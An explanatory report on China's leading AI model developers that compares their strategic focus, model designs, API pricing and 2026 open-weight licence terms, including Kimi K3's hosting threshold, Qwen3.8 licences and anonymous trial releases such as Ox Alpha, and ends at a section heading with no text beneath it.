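# How China's leading AI developers differ in strategic focus: open-source, multimodal, agent and research-led labs

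## The companies compared and how to recognise their focus

More than a dozen Chinese companies train their own large AI models, the software behind chatbots, coding assistants and video generators. Some are internet giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance, some are start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and one, Meituan, is mainly a food-delivery company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier of the technology (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and contrasts them with dozens of Chinese companies. The field is so crowded that people who write about it label developers by focus, such as "open-source", "research-led", "multimodal" or "agents". Judging whether these labels match what the companies do with their people and money takes some knowledge of how the models work and who makes them.

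### How companies build and sell a model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these weights. The program processes an enormous body of text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and predicts each next token. The training software adjusts the weights when a prediction is off. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and the software adjusts the weights according to a score for the result. The finished model is a set of files, and anyone who has them can run it.

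DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all use mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the model's parameters, the active parameters, processes each token. MiniMax's M4, released in December 2026, has about 2.74 trillion parameters, of which about 66 billion, or roughly one in forty, are active, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek公开AI风险管理政策；MiniMax M4 上线，面向长时间编程和智能体任务* (2026), a daily digest from a Chinese news site. DeepSeek (2026) reports that its V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, with 8 billion active while the model reads and 16 billion while it writes. The total determines how much memory the machines need, while the active number determines how much calculation each token takes and therefore a good part of the cost of running the model. Both models can take into account up to a million tokens of text at once, enough for several long novels. This limit is called the context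 window.

A customer can use such a model without handling the weights. The developer runs it on its own machines, and the customer's software sends and receives text through an API (application programming interface), at a price per million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists DeepSeek's off-peak rates per million tokens as $0.15 for new input, $0.60 for output, and $0.003 for input the system has already read and stored. Peak rates are double. The lower rate for stored input matters most for agents, models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal, because they reread the same material many times. At off-peak rates, rereading a million stored tokens fifty times costs $0.15, the same as reading them once as new input.

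A developer can also publish a model's weights, making it an open-weight model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) describes a release of the weights, a technical report and key parts of the training infrastructure, with permission for developers anywhere to download, run and adapt the model. Moonshot also sells API access to it. API access and downloads can start on different days. Moonshot unveiled the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the download on 5 November. Whether an open-weight model also counts as open-source depends on its licence.

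Once a developer releases a model's weights, other firms can host the model, which means running it on their own machines and selling access to it. 凤凰网 notes that some providers already serve DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models from American or European servers. The original developer then loses control. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the safety filters on DeepSeek's own servers are not included with the weights, so the company now assesses downloads and online services separately.

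### Platform companies and start-ups

A platform company is a large firm with other businesses that also builds models. *Forget the Leaderboard*, published by the newsletter Tech Buzz China (2026) in May, counted ten Chinese labs active at the frontier. Five belong to platform companies: Qwen at Alibaba, Seed at ByteDance (whose chatbot is Doubao), Hunyuan at Tencent, MiMo at the phone maker Xiaomi and LongCat at Meituan. The other five, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun, are standalone companies. The search company Baidu and the video app Kuaishou are also platform companies with their own models, but they are not among the ten.

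The groups differ mostly in their access to users. A platform company can put a new model into an app that people already use every day, while a start-up has to build an audience, win business customers one by one, or sell through another company's cloud. Caixin's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) reports that ByteDance's Doubao had 172 million monthly users by December 2025, while Moonshot's Kimi assistant had fallen from 36 million in November 2024 to 9.67 million by September 2025. But a platform's advantage is limited to its own apps. Tech Buzz China reports that when ByteDance's Doubao agent tried to act inside WeChat, Taobao and Alipay, which belong to Tencent, Alibaba and Alibaba's affiliate Ant, all three restricted it.

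The groups overlap somewhat. Tencent builds its own models and is also the largest outside investor in DeepSeek's first funding round, with about 10 billion yuan, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*.

Before DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, most of the attention went to six other start-ups, which investors and the press nicknamed the "six tigers": Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. Two of them have since stopped trying to build frontier general-purpose models. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, gave up training foundation models (the large general models that other products are built on) in mid-2024 and turned to products for industries such as gaming and legal services. Alibaba later absorbed its model and infrastructure teams. Baichuan, the company of the former search-engine executive Wang Xiaochuan, began cutting its spending on general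 models at the end of 2024 and moved into healthcare. Gul still lists Baichuan as having its own model family, but a firm can maintain models without trying to match the best ones.

The four that stayed paid heavily for it. Caixin puts Zhipu's net loss in the first half of 2025 at 2.36 billion yuan, about twelve times its revenue of 191 million, and MiniMax's loss over the first three quarters at roughly 3.6 billion. Both filed to sell shares in Hong Kong that December and had listed by the following April. Moonshot responded to its shrinking audience by concentrating on its models. StepFun did not compete for app users and became a supplier of models to phone makers, including Honor, OPPO and ZTE.

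DeepSeek, which was never one of the AI tigers, began as a side project at the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs DeepSeek.

### The developers and their usual labels

The four common labels for AI developers have roughly these meanings. An open-source developer publishes its models so that others can download and build on them. A research-led developer prioritises new model designs and training methods over products. An agent developer builds models mainly to carry out long tasks with tools. A multimodal developer builds models that take in or produce images, sound or video as well as text.

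For platform companies, the table gives the year the whole firm was founded, not the year its AI team was formed. The model listed is the latest flagship or, failing that, the model family.

| Developer | Founded | City | Founder or parent | Latest flagship, December 2026 | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Hangzhou | Liang Wenfeng; High-Flyer | V4.1-Flash-1017 (October 2026) | Research-led; also open-source |
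| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1999 | Hangzhou | Alibaba Group | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Open-source |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 2023 | Beijing | Yang Zhilin | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Agent |
| Zhipu (Z.ai, GLM) | 2019 | Beijing | Tang Jie and colleagues; spun out of Tsinghua University | GLM-5.4 (November 2026) | Agent |
| MiniMax | 2021 | Shanghai | Yan Junjie | M4 (December 2026) | Multimodal |
| ByteDance (Seed, Doubao) | 2012 | Beijing | ByteDance | Seedance 2.5 for video (July 2026); Seed language models | Multimodal |
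| StepFun | 2023 | Shanghai | Jiang Daxin | Step family | Multimodal |
| Tencent (Hunyuan) | 1998 | Shenzhen | Tencent | Hunyuan family | None settled |
| Baidu (Ernie) | 2000 | Beijing | Baidu | Ernie family | None settled |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 2010 | Beijing | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | None settled |
| Meituan (LongCat) | 2010 | Beijing | Meituan | LongCat 2.0 (June 2026) | None settled |
| Kuaishou (Kling) | 2011 | Beijing | Kuaishou | Kling family, for video | Multimodal |

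The flagship column will go out of date fastest. November alone brought new models from Alibaba, Zhipu and Baidu, according to *模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a review of the month by 新华网, China's state news agency. In its most intensive reasoning mode, Qwen4-Max used 35% fewer tokens than its predecessor and cost about 60% less per task. Zhipu added image understanding to GLM-5.4 and extended the model's coding to games, 3D modelling and mechanical design.

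A company's newest model is also not always the best it can build. V4.1-Flash is the smallest member of a new DeepSeek family, and DeepSeek has said a larger V4.1-Pro will follow. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax has kept some of M4's capabilities out of the public version and offers them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions.

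### Four tests of strategic focus

Strategic focus means where a company puts its scarce staff, computing power and money, which may differ from what it says about itself. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that at a MiniMax event in Shanghai in December, Yan Junjie rated M4 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint on building it. When a company in that position trains a video model, it has fewer chips left for a coding model, so an observer can infer something about its priorities from the models it chooses to train.

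An internal budget would be the best evidence of a company's focus, but outsiders rarely see one. Caixin reports that Moonshot devotes 80% of its effort to foundational research, though "effort" could mean staff, chips or money, and a company may divide each of these differently. Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence: what a company says about itself, whom it hires, what it publishes and releases, and what earns its revenue.

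The easiest evidence to find is how a company describes itself. DeepSeek calls itself "an AI research company" on its website. Moonshot's slogans have changed more. Kimi's research pages present the K2 model under the words "Open Agentic Intelligence", K2.5 under "Visual Agentic Intelligence" and K3 under "Open Frontier Intelligence". The same website offers a desktop agent, a coding agent and a browser extension for agents, so the new slogans may not mean that Moonshot changed direction. Slogans are easy to change, and companies have good reason to choose ones that currently appeal to investors and recruits. They still show what a company would like to be, which is useful if the other evidence agrees.

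Hiring costs money, so it is harder to fake. In September 2026 the head of the team behind DeepSeek Harness, the company's agent software, advertised about 150 engineering places at once, as 刘 reports. That is a large commitment to a product for a company that describes itself in terms of research. But an advert shows only an intention, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the places DeepSeek filled. Some recruiting never reaches the job boards. 凤凰网, relaying the business magazine *Caijing*, describes MiniMax giving vacancies for robotics specialists to a few chosen headhunters (though one such post did appear on its careers page), while a small team at Moonshot looked for similar people through personal referrals. ByteDance posted more new AI jobs than any other Chinese technology company in the first ten months of 2025, but that may only reflect its size. The share of a company's posts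 that goes to each kind of work is more useful than the total, and a later section uses such data.

A company's dated publications and releases, including models, technical reports, code and weights, can indicate its focus. Sometimes the focus is clear, as with StepFun, which had released 29 models by late 2025, most of them multimodal. More often, a single release covers several areas. DeepSeek's October update, for example, improved reasoning, coding, agent tasks and image understanding, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026). A list of releases does not show how much computing power went into each one, and it omits work that a company abandons or keeps for internal use. A simple count also gives a small experimental model the same weight as a trillion-parameter flagship.

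Revenue shows what customers will pay for. Zhipu, for example, earns its money mainly from businesses, with services for sectors such as finance and healthcare, so any account of the company should include those customers. But when a company loses twelve times what it earns, investors fund most of the work, and sales are a poor guide to how their money is spent. Revenue also lags, because this year's sales come largely from products the company chose to build a year or two ago. The figures are patchy too, because private start-ups, unlike listed ones, usually don't publish accounts, and platform companies can fold their model income into a much larger cloud or advertising business.

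Where these kinds of evidence conflict, hiring and revenue deserve more weight than self-description, because somebody has had to spend money to produce them.

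## What "open-source" means in practice

Of the four labels, "open-source" is the easiest to check because licences are public, but people still use it loosely. Alibaba describes Qwen as the world's most-downloaded open-source model family, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026), although the licence on the largest downloadable Qwen model restricts who may build a business on it.

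### Definitions and the contents of a release

The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. Under that definition, users must be able to get the source code, change it and pass it on, and the licence may not exclude any group of people or any kind of use. A licence that is free for everyone except large cloud companies therefore does not meet the definition, and neither does one that forbids military use.

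This definition doesn't fit AI models well. Programmers write and edit source code directly, but training produces a model's weights. Someone who has the weights can run and adjust the model without learning how to build another. In October 2024 the Initiative published a separate definition for AI, which covers the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system.

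Very few models meet the 2024 definition, though OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, does. The Chinese flagship models would almost certainly all fail its data requirement, so it is little help in distinguishing their developers. A looser test is more useful here: an open-weight model is also open-source if its licence does not limit who may use it or for what purpose.

Developers also differ in what they publish alongside the weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with code and a technical report, both linked from the model card, *Kimi K3*. When Alibaba launched its own large model in August 2026, it had no technical report ready and disclosed neither its training data nor its methods, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a review from the education company DeepLearning.AI. DeepSeek wrote detailed reports on its V3 and R1 models and in February 2025 released several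 of the software tools behind them. Zhipu did much the same for GLM-4.5, including the software it uses for reinforcement learning. MiniMax puts the weights of its main language models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. All five withhold the text they used to train their models.

The download can also be a lesser version of the product. Alibaba's big open model has the unlovely name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for its 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. It reads only text, and users cannot switch off its step-by-step reasoning. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, uses the name Qwen3.8-Max for the official version on its own servers, which also reads images, can answer without reasoning first and comes with built-in tools. That version handles a million tokens by default, while the download handles about 262,000 unless the user extends it. A company that downloads the weights to avoid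 Alibaba's cloud gets most of the language model but has to do without the rest. (Most people call both versions Qwen3.8-Max, and so does the licence.)

### The licences of 2026

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software, provided that copies keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash both carry it, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (周, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu that compares the year's licences. A cloud company of any size can therefore sell access to either model without paying the developer.

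Zhipu licensed the first ChatGLM-6B only for non-commercial research and required businesses to register before using ChatGLM2 or ChatGLM3. It switched to the more permissive MIT license with GLM-4.5.

Apache 2.0 is nearly as permissive. It adds an explicit patent licence and requires people to mark the files they change. Alibaba chose it for Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for consumer hardware.

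Moonshot began with the MIT licence and has been moving away from it. In July 2025, Moonshot AI (2025) added a paragraph to the licence for Kimi K2 that required commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" on their interface. The programmer Simon Willison noted at the time that K2.5 had the same rule with the new name. With K3, Moonshot stopped describing its terms as a modified MIT licence. It also consistently calls the model "open weight" instead of "open source", for which Willison (2026) credits the company in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

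The K3 licence, printed in full with Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download, adds a rule on model hosting, or "model as a service". Moonshot defines this as giving outsiders access to the model, or to further training of it, in a way that lets them meaningfully control the inputs, parameters or training data. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it or any of its affiliates runs such a business and the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve consecutive months.

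The licence text counts all of the group's revenue toward the $20 million. *免费的代价* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, incorrectly describes the figure as revenue from hosting. Under the licence, a retailer with $5 billion in sales and a tiny hosting subsidiary would need Moonshot's agreement, even to put K3 in its shopping app.

Moonshot exempts several kinds of use. A company can use K3 internally without an agreement, as long as outsiders get neither the model nor its output. It also doesn't need an agreement to use K3 through Moonshot's own products or a certified partner. Building the model into particular features of a finished product does not count as hosting, and neither does passing requests to a model on someone else's servers. The old branding rule still applies, now with the name "Kimi K3".

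Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already passes it. That is a fair description of the American market. But 周 points out that in China, even the largest independent seller of tokens, SiliconFlow, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. The rule there mostly applies to the cloud businesses of large platforms such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu.

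Some users think the rule disqualifies K3 from being called open-weight. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, one argues that the hardware costs around a million dollars, so any company able to run the model would be too big to do so freely. Another replies that it is natural for Moonshot to protect an expensive model from very large companies. The complaint is partly right about hosting firms, which need high revenue to cover the cost of their machines. But a hospital, engineering firm or university with enough hardware can run K3 for its own staff without asking permission.

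The branding rule is also ambiguous. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a message sent to an Open Source Initiative mailing list when K2 came out, Duan (2025) asked what it means for a model to be "used for" a product. For example, someone might use Kimi only to clean a dataset and then train a different model on it. Duan also asked how to count monthly users when the licence lets people sublicense the model. Moonshot kept the phrase "used for" in the K3 licence.

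Customers who rent K3 instead of downloading it may face other rules. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the models or their output to build competing AI systems. The K3 licence contains no such ban.

It is unclear whether Moonshot kept these terms for Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode reports that the November model is the same size as K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters and about 104 billion active, and announces the weights without mentioning a licence. Moonshot rewrote its terms between K2.5 and K3, so a hosting company would be unwise to assume that K3's terms still apply.

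Alibaba adopted Moonshot's idea within weeks. Its licence for Qwen3.8-Max sets a higher threshold, at $50 million of group revenue in twelve consecutive months, but applies it to more kinds of business. According to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026), the rule covers both hosting firms and makers of "AI work assistants", and the licence sets no geographic limits. eWeek adds that internal use is exempt.

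A related licence, for the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, defines a work assistant as an independent product designed mainly for AI-assisted coding or office work, and gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. The definition excludes translation tools, shopping assistants, and assistants that are only a feature of another kind of product. A map company can therefore put Qwen in its app, but a company that sells a rival to Qoder has to negotiate once its corporate group is large enough.

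Any company with a hosting or work-assistant business must get a separate licence before using Flash-Next commercially, even if it has no revenue. The model was released on 26 August and, according to 周, is an experimental preview of the Qwen4 design. Oddly, its terms are stricter than those of the 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship released two weeks earlier.

MiniMax has changed its licence terms most often. It labelled M2 with the MIT licence and later changed the label to "modified MIT", as MiniMax's *Update LICENSE* records. In April 2026, it banned all commercial use of M2.7 without prior written permission (MiniMax, 2026). Individuals could still run the model on their own machines, for example to write code, and universities and non-profits could use it for non-commercial research and teaching.

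Two months later MiniMax relaxed its terms for M3. Under the new licence, a business whose M3-based products earn up to $20 million a year must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and send MiniMax one email. Above $20 million, it needs written permission. The threshold is the same as Moonshot's, but MiniMax counts the revenue of the products that use the model, not the whole group's.

Both MiniMax licences also prohibit some uses whatever the revenue, including any military purpose and the spreading of false information with intent to harm. These bans alone would keep M2.7 and M3 from being open-source. (For its video model H3, MiniMax went further and excluded whole countries.)

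### The terms applied to four businesses

The differences are easier to see with four hypothetical customers. The first is a hosting start-up that earns $19 million a year, all from selling API access. The second is a cloud company with annual revenue of $10 billion that wants to add the model to its catalogue. The third is a bank that wants its staff to use the model on internal documents, with nothing going to customers. The fourth is a software company that earns $60 million a year from a coding assistant with the model built in and does not sell API access. The table omits the duty to keep the copyright notice, which applies in every case.

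| Model | Hosting start-up, $19 million | Cloud company, $10 billion | Bank, internal use | Coding tool, $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash (MIT) | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Apache 2.0) | Free; mark changed files if passing them on | Same | Free | Same |
| Kimi K3 | Free | Separate agreement; "Kimi K3" shown on very large products | Free | Free |
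| Qwen3.8-Max | Free | Separate licence | Free | Separate licence |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Separate licence | Separate licence; model name shown on very large products | Free | Separate licence |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Written permission and label | Written permission and label | Probably written permission | Written permission and label |
| MiniMax M3 | Label and one email | Label; written permission if the M3 products earn over $20 million | Unclear | Label and written permission |

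Once the start-up's revenue over twelve months passes $20 million, it can keep using K3 only with the agreement of Moonshot, which sells the same service. The threshold for Qwen3.8-Max is $50 million.

For the coding tool, K3 is instead the less restrictive flagship. The company can use K3 freely because building a model into an end-user product does not count as hosting, and its monthly revenue of about $5 million is far below the branding threshold. If it also sold direct API access to K3, it would need Moonshot's agreement. Under the Qwen3.8-Max licence, the tool counts as a work assistant with revenue above $50 million, so the company must negotiate.

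The cloud company's obligations depend largely on whose revenue counts. If it launched an M3 service that brought in $5 million a year, it would apparently only have to add a label and email MiniMax, while the same service built on K3 would need a separate agreement from the first day. The M3 requirement is uncertain because MiniMax refers to "such products and services" without explaining whether that means the M3 service or the cloud platform around it. 周 reports that some developers still found M3's definition of commercial use vague.

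The bank has a similar problem. Moonshot and Alibaba explicitly exempt internal use, but MiniMax does not, and its definition of commercial use covers some work that only supports a company's operations. A careful bank would check with MiniMax before installing M3, or choose a model with a simpler licence.

### Alibaba's changing terms

In 2023 a company with more than 100 million monthly users had to apply to Alibaba before it could use the first open Qwen models. The next year Alibaba moved most of its smaller models to Apache 2.0 but kept the largest open one, Qwen2.5-72B, under Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024). In April 2025 it released the whole open Qwen3 family under Apache 2.0. 周 thinks Alibaba loosened its terms to attract more developers.

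Qwen lists eight Qwen3.5 models released between 16 February and 2 March 2026, with 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters, and two Qwen3.6 models released in April. But according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, another DeepLearning.AI review, Alibaba had not opened the weights of its top-tier models since late 2025, and it kept those of Qwen3.7-Max closed too when it released the model in May.

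Willison's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* describes a reversal in August. Alibaba released the weights of its flagship on 12 August and those of Qwen3.8-27B two days later.

The flagship Qwen3.8-Max has a stricter licence than Apache 2.0, but it is more open than Qwen3.7-Max, which users could not run on their own machines in June on any terms. Qwen describes the release as the first time it has opened a Max-class model. Forkast treats the licence as the end of the Apache era and a tightening of Alibaba's grip, which seems half right.

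Flash-Next is better evidence of a retreat. Its nearest counterpart, Qwen3-Next, also previewed a new design, and Alibaba released it under Apache 2.0 in September 2025. Developers noticed the difference, and one discussion on the Flash-Next page is titled "Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?" But Flash-Next is a single experimental model, and Alibaba changed licences twice in that one month, so its licence is weak evidence about Alibaba's later terms.

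### Companies and release dates that fit the label badly

ByteDance sells access to its main Doubao models through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, and has generally kept their weights private. But in August 2025 its Seed team released Seed-OSS, a language model with 36 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. Seed-OSS has a more open licence than Moonshot's Kimi K3, but Moonshot has at least as strong a claim to being called an open-source developer, because it published the best model it had while ByteDance released a side product.

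Baidu is harder to classify because it changed its policy. In April 2024 its chief executive, Robin Li, argued that open-source models would fall further behind. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's R1 became famous, Baidu announced that it would open its next generation of models, and on 30 June it released ten versions of Ernie 4.5 under Apache 2.0. In November 2025 it introduced Ernie 5.0 through its own services, without downloadable weights, so the open-source label that fit Baidu in July was out of date by the end of the year.

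"Open-source" therefore describes a model more reliably than a company. Whether the label fits a company depends on whether it regularly opens its strongest models, and on what terms. DeepSeek has the clearest claim. Zhipu also has a good claim because, according to 周, it has used the MIT licence for its open flagships since GLM-4.5. Moonshot opens its flagships with limits on large hosts, and Alibaba has changed its policy on flagships within a single year.

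A developer can also call a model open before releasing its weights. Moonshot introduced K3 in its own apps and API on 16 July 2026. The announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), described it as "the world's first open 3T-class model". Moonshot promised the weights by 27 July and released them that day. For the eleven days in between, nobody else could run the model, so anyone who wanted to use K3 had to get it from Moonshot. The company said it used the time to align technical details with hosting partners and the people who maintain the software for running models, which is plausible for a download of 1.56 terabytes.

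Developers now commonly announce their largest models before releasing the weights. Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Releases New Qwen Model, Consolidates AI Office Tools* (2026), and released the weights nine days later. K3.1 Pro's weights followed about two weeks after its launch. Both companies delivered, and delays this short hardly matter to a business planning for the next year. They matter more to anyone who judges openness on launch day, when the company has only promised the weights.

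Other companies began selling access to K3 almost as soon as its weights arrived. Willison counted seven providers that day on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. One user in the Moonshot AI discussion blames the licence, arguing that hosts who need Moonshot's permission will not undercut it. That may be right, but one day's prices are weak evidence, and hosts who had only just installed such a large model might have copied Moonshot's price because they had no better one to use.

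### Anonymous trial releases

Some developers put a model online before saying it is theirs. In February 2026 a model called Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, and five days later Zhipu revealed that it was GLM-5. The company did the same on 20 August with Ox Alpha, which was released without a maker's name, a parameter count or a technical report. It was free to use, accepted images and video, and could take in about a million tokens at once.

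钛媒体 reports that Ox Alpha became the most-used model on OpenRouter on its first day and ended DeepSeek's 56-day run at the top of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Developers guessed that it came from Xiaomi or Tencent. After six days, Zhipu said the model was its own and released it as GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence. Zhipu says it had served more than 500,000 users and 13 million sessions through the model at its own expense.

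Other Chinese developers have done the same. 钛媒体 lists Hunter Alpha from Xiaomi, Elephant Alpha from Ant and Owl Alpha from Meituan. OpenAI had already tested GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter under the name Quasar Alpha in April 2025.

Such a trial lets a developer see how its model handles real work at scale, and testers cannot mark the model down for being Chinese. The developer can withdraw the model without embarrassment if the results are poor, or have favourable reviews ready for launch day if they are good. For example, the independent researcher Ben Davis tested Ox Alpha on ten programming tasks and measured a pass rate of about 80%, against 65% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten tasks are far too few to rank the models, but the result was good publicity for a model that no developer had yet claimed.

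Until its maker comes forward, such a model is free to use but otherwise closed. Users have no weights, no licence and no company to hold responsible, and they may not know what happens to their data. OpenRouter stated on its Ox Alpha page that the anonymous provider kept prompts and replies but did not train on them, while OpenCode promised that nothing would be kept. OpenRouter's general terms for anonymous models allowed providers to train on what users typed. 钛媒体 found no public explanation that reconciled these statements. A programmer who pasted an employer's code into Ox Alpha that week could not check which of them applied.

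## Why companies release weights and how they earn money

Developers don't charge for the weights of an open model, so they must earn money in other ways. Most sell API access or subscriptions, some install models for customers, and a platform company can also rent out the machines that run them. The commercial argument for giving the weights away is that they attract users, who spread the model's reputation and write software that works with it. According to this argument, some of those users then pay the original developer, and that revenue exceeds what it loses to other companies hosting the same model.

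The argument needs every one of these steps. The last is the most doubtful.

### From free downloads to paying customers

Free weights bring in some users. 未尽研究's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) reports that the American coding tool Cursor adapted one of Moonshot's open models and that Harvey, an American legal AI company, is building on Kimi K3. Companies like these want a model they can change and run where they like.

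But the K3 launch suggests that most customers choose a model for its quality. Within 48 hours, requests were close to the limit of Moonshot's computing capacity, and on 19 July the company stopped taking new consumer subscriptions, according to 澎湃新闻's *Kimi K3全面开源* (2026). Moonshot released the weights eight days later. The promised release may have drawn some developers, but people trying to subscribe presumably wanted to use the chatbot.

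Outside engineers improve an open model's tooling. Huawei had K3 running on its Ascend chips on release day. Alibaba's cloud and chip engineers worked with Moonshot's Kimi team to run it on Alibaba's own chips, and 澎湃新闻 reports that they cut the wait for the first token by about 35% and raised output per chip 1.8 times. Moonshot gained a model that runs well on Chinese hardware, which is valuable while American export controls limit its access to advanced chips. Alibaba also gained, because it sells K3 through its own API. Better tools can therefore make it cheaper for other companies to compete with the model's developer.

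Zhipu offers the best evidence on whether users will pay, because it is listed and publishes accounts. Between the start of 2026 and the end of August, its daily paying users grew by 603% and its token use grew more than 40-fold, while its average API price roughly doubled (李, 2026, *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*). Anyone could download Zhipu's flagship model for free during most of that period, so free weights evidently did not make API access worthless.

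Customers pay because they need machines, speed and reliability as well as the weights, as 周 points out. A model the size of Kimi K3 is far too large for most companies to run themselves. Some customers also pay for custom work on a model they could have downloaded. The Saudi company HUMAIN commissioned MiniMax to build an Arabic model on top of the open-weight M3, according to 钛媒体.

None of this proves that openness caused the sales. Zhipu released four new models in eight months, just as demand for AI coding took off, and might have grown quickly with closed weights too. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed and together had more than $100 billion in annualised revenue (usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve) by August, according to 未尽研究, which estimated the total for Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot at slightly over $2 billion. It attributes the gap partly to the difficulty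 of earning money from open models, but also to weaker models and to lower demand and ability to pay in China. The totals don't show how much each factor matters. The $2 billion estimate was soon out of date, because Zhipu alone announced $1.6 billion a week later.

### What developers lose to other hosts

After Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it could serve only about 10% of the calls to the model. Outside hosts served most of the rest, according to *智谱分析师交流会* (李, 2026), an account of a call with analysts. That looks like a bad deal for Zhipu, which had trained the model and earned nothing from most of its use.

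But Zhipu did not have the machines to serve those calls. It had been rationing its coding subscription, at one point to 500 places a day, so it would have had to turn away much of the business that went to the hosts. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, who makes a similar case for Moonshot, arguing that a developer short of chips can use open weights to "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. The hosts also did not take every customer permanently. When Zhipu fully reopened its coding subscription around the start of August, sales rose more than 15-fold.

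This defence weakens as a developer buys more machines. In September Zhipu completed $5 billion of new financing and told analysts that computing power was no longer the main limit on its revenue in the short term. After that, a call served by another host was more likely to be one Zhipu could have sold.

The value of such a call to Zhipu depends on its margin. In the first half of 2026, its API business kept 24.6% of its revenue after direct costs, up from slightly below zero a year earlier, so a call that sells for 100 yuan leaves Zhipu about 25 yuan. If another host sold the call at the same price and paid Zhipu a quarter of it, Zhipu would earn about as much without supplying any machines. The company is aiming for a margin of about 50% within 12 to 18 months, according to *智谱电话会* (龙, 2026). At that margin, Zhipu would lose 50 yuan on each such sale that went to another host, and even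 a 30% share would replace only 30 yuan of that loss.

Under the MIT licence, outside hosts owe the developer nothing, so the developer needs some other advantage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly thinks his company's advantage is its low costs. According to a leaked note of an investor meeting, cited by 周, Liang said that DeepSeek sets prices to recover its costs in ten months and that outside hosts cannot match those costs. He argued that even when models are fully open, few companies have the will or the staff to run them as efficiently.

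That claim became somewhat harder to defend on 13 August, when DeepSeek released new V4-Pro weights under the MIT licence and announced a rise in the model's peak output price from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens (about $0.89 to $4.02). A rival host with costs of 15 yuan per million tokens, for example, would have lost money matching the old price but could undercut the new peak price and still make a profit. 周 also notes that the increase gives hosts more room. Liang may still be right about costs, but he was talking to investors and had an incentive to sound confident.

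Other Chinese developers have been raising prices too. 吕 (2026) reports in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* that the average output price for Chinese APIs rose from about 12.2 yuan per million tokens in early 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026. Meanwhile, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% in August. If both trends continue, Chinese developers will find it harder to win customers on price alone.

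### Zhipu's move from installations to API sales

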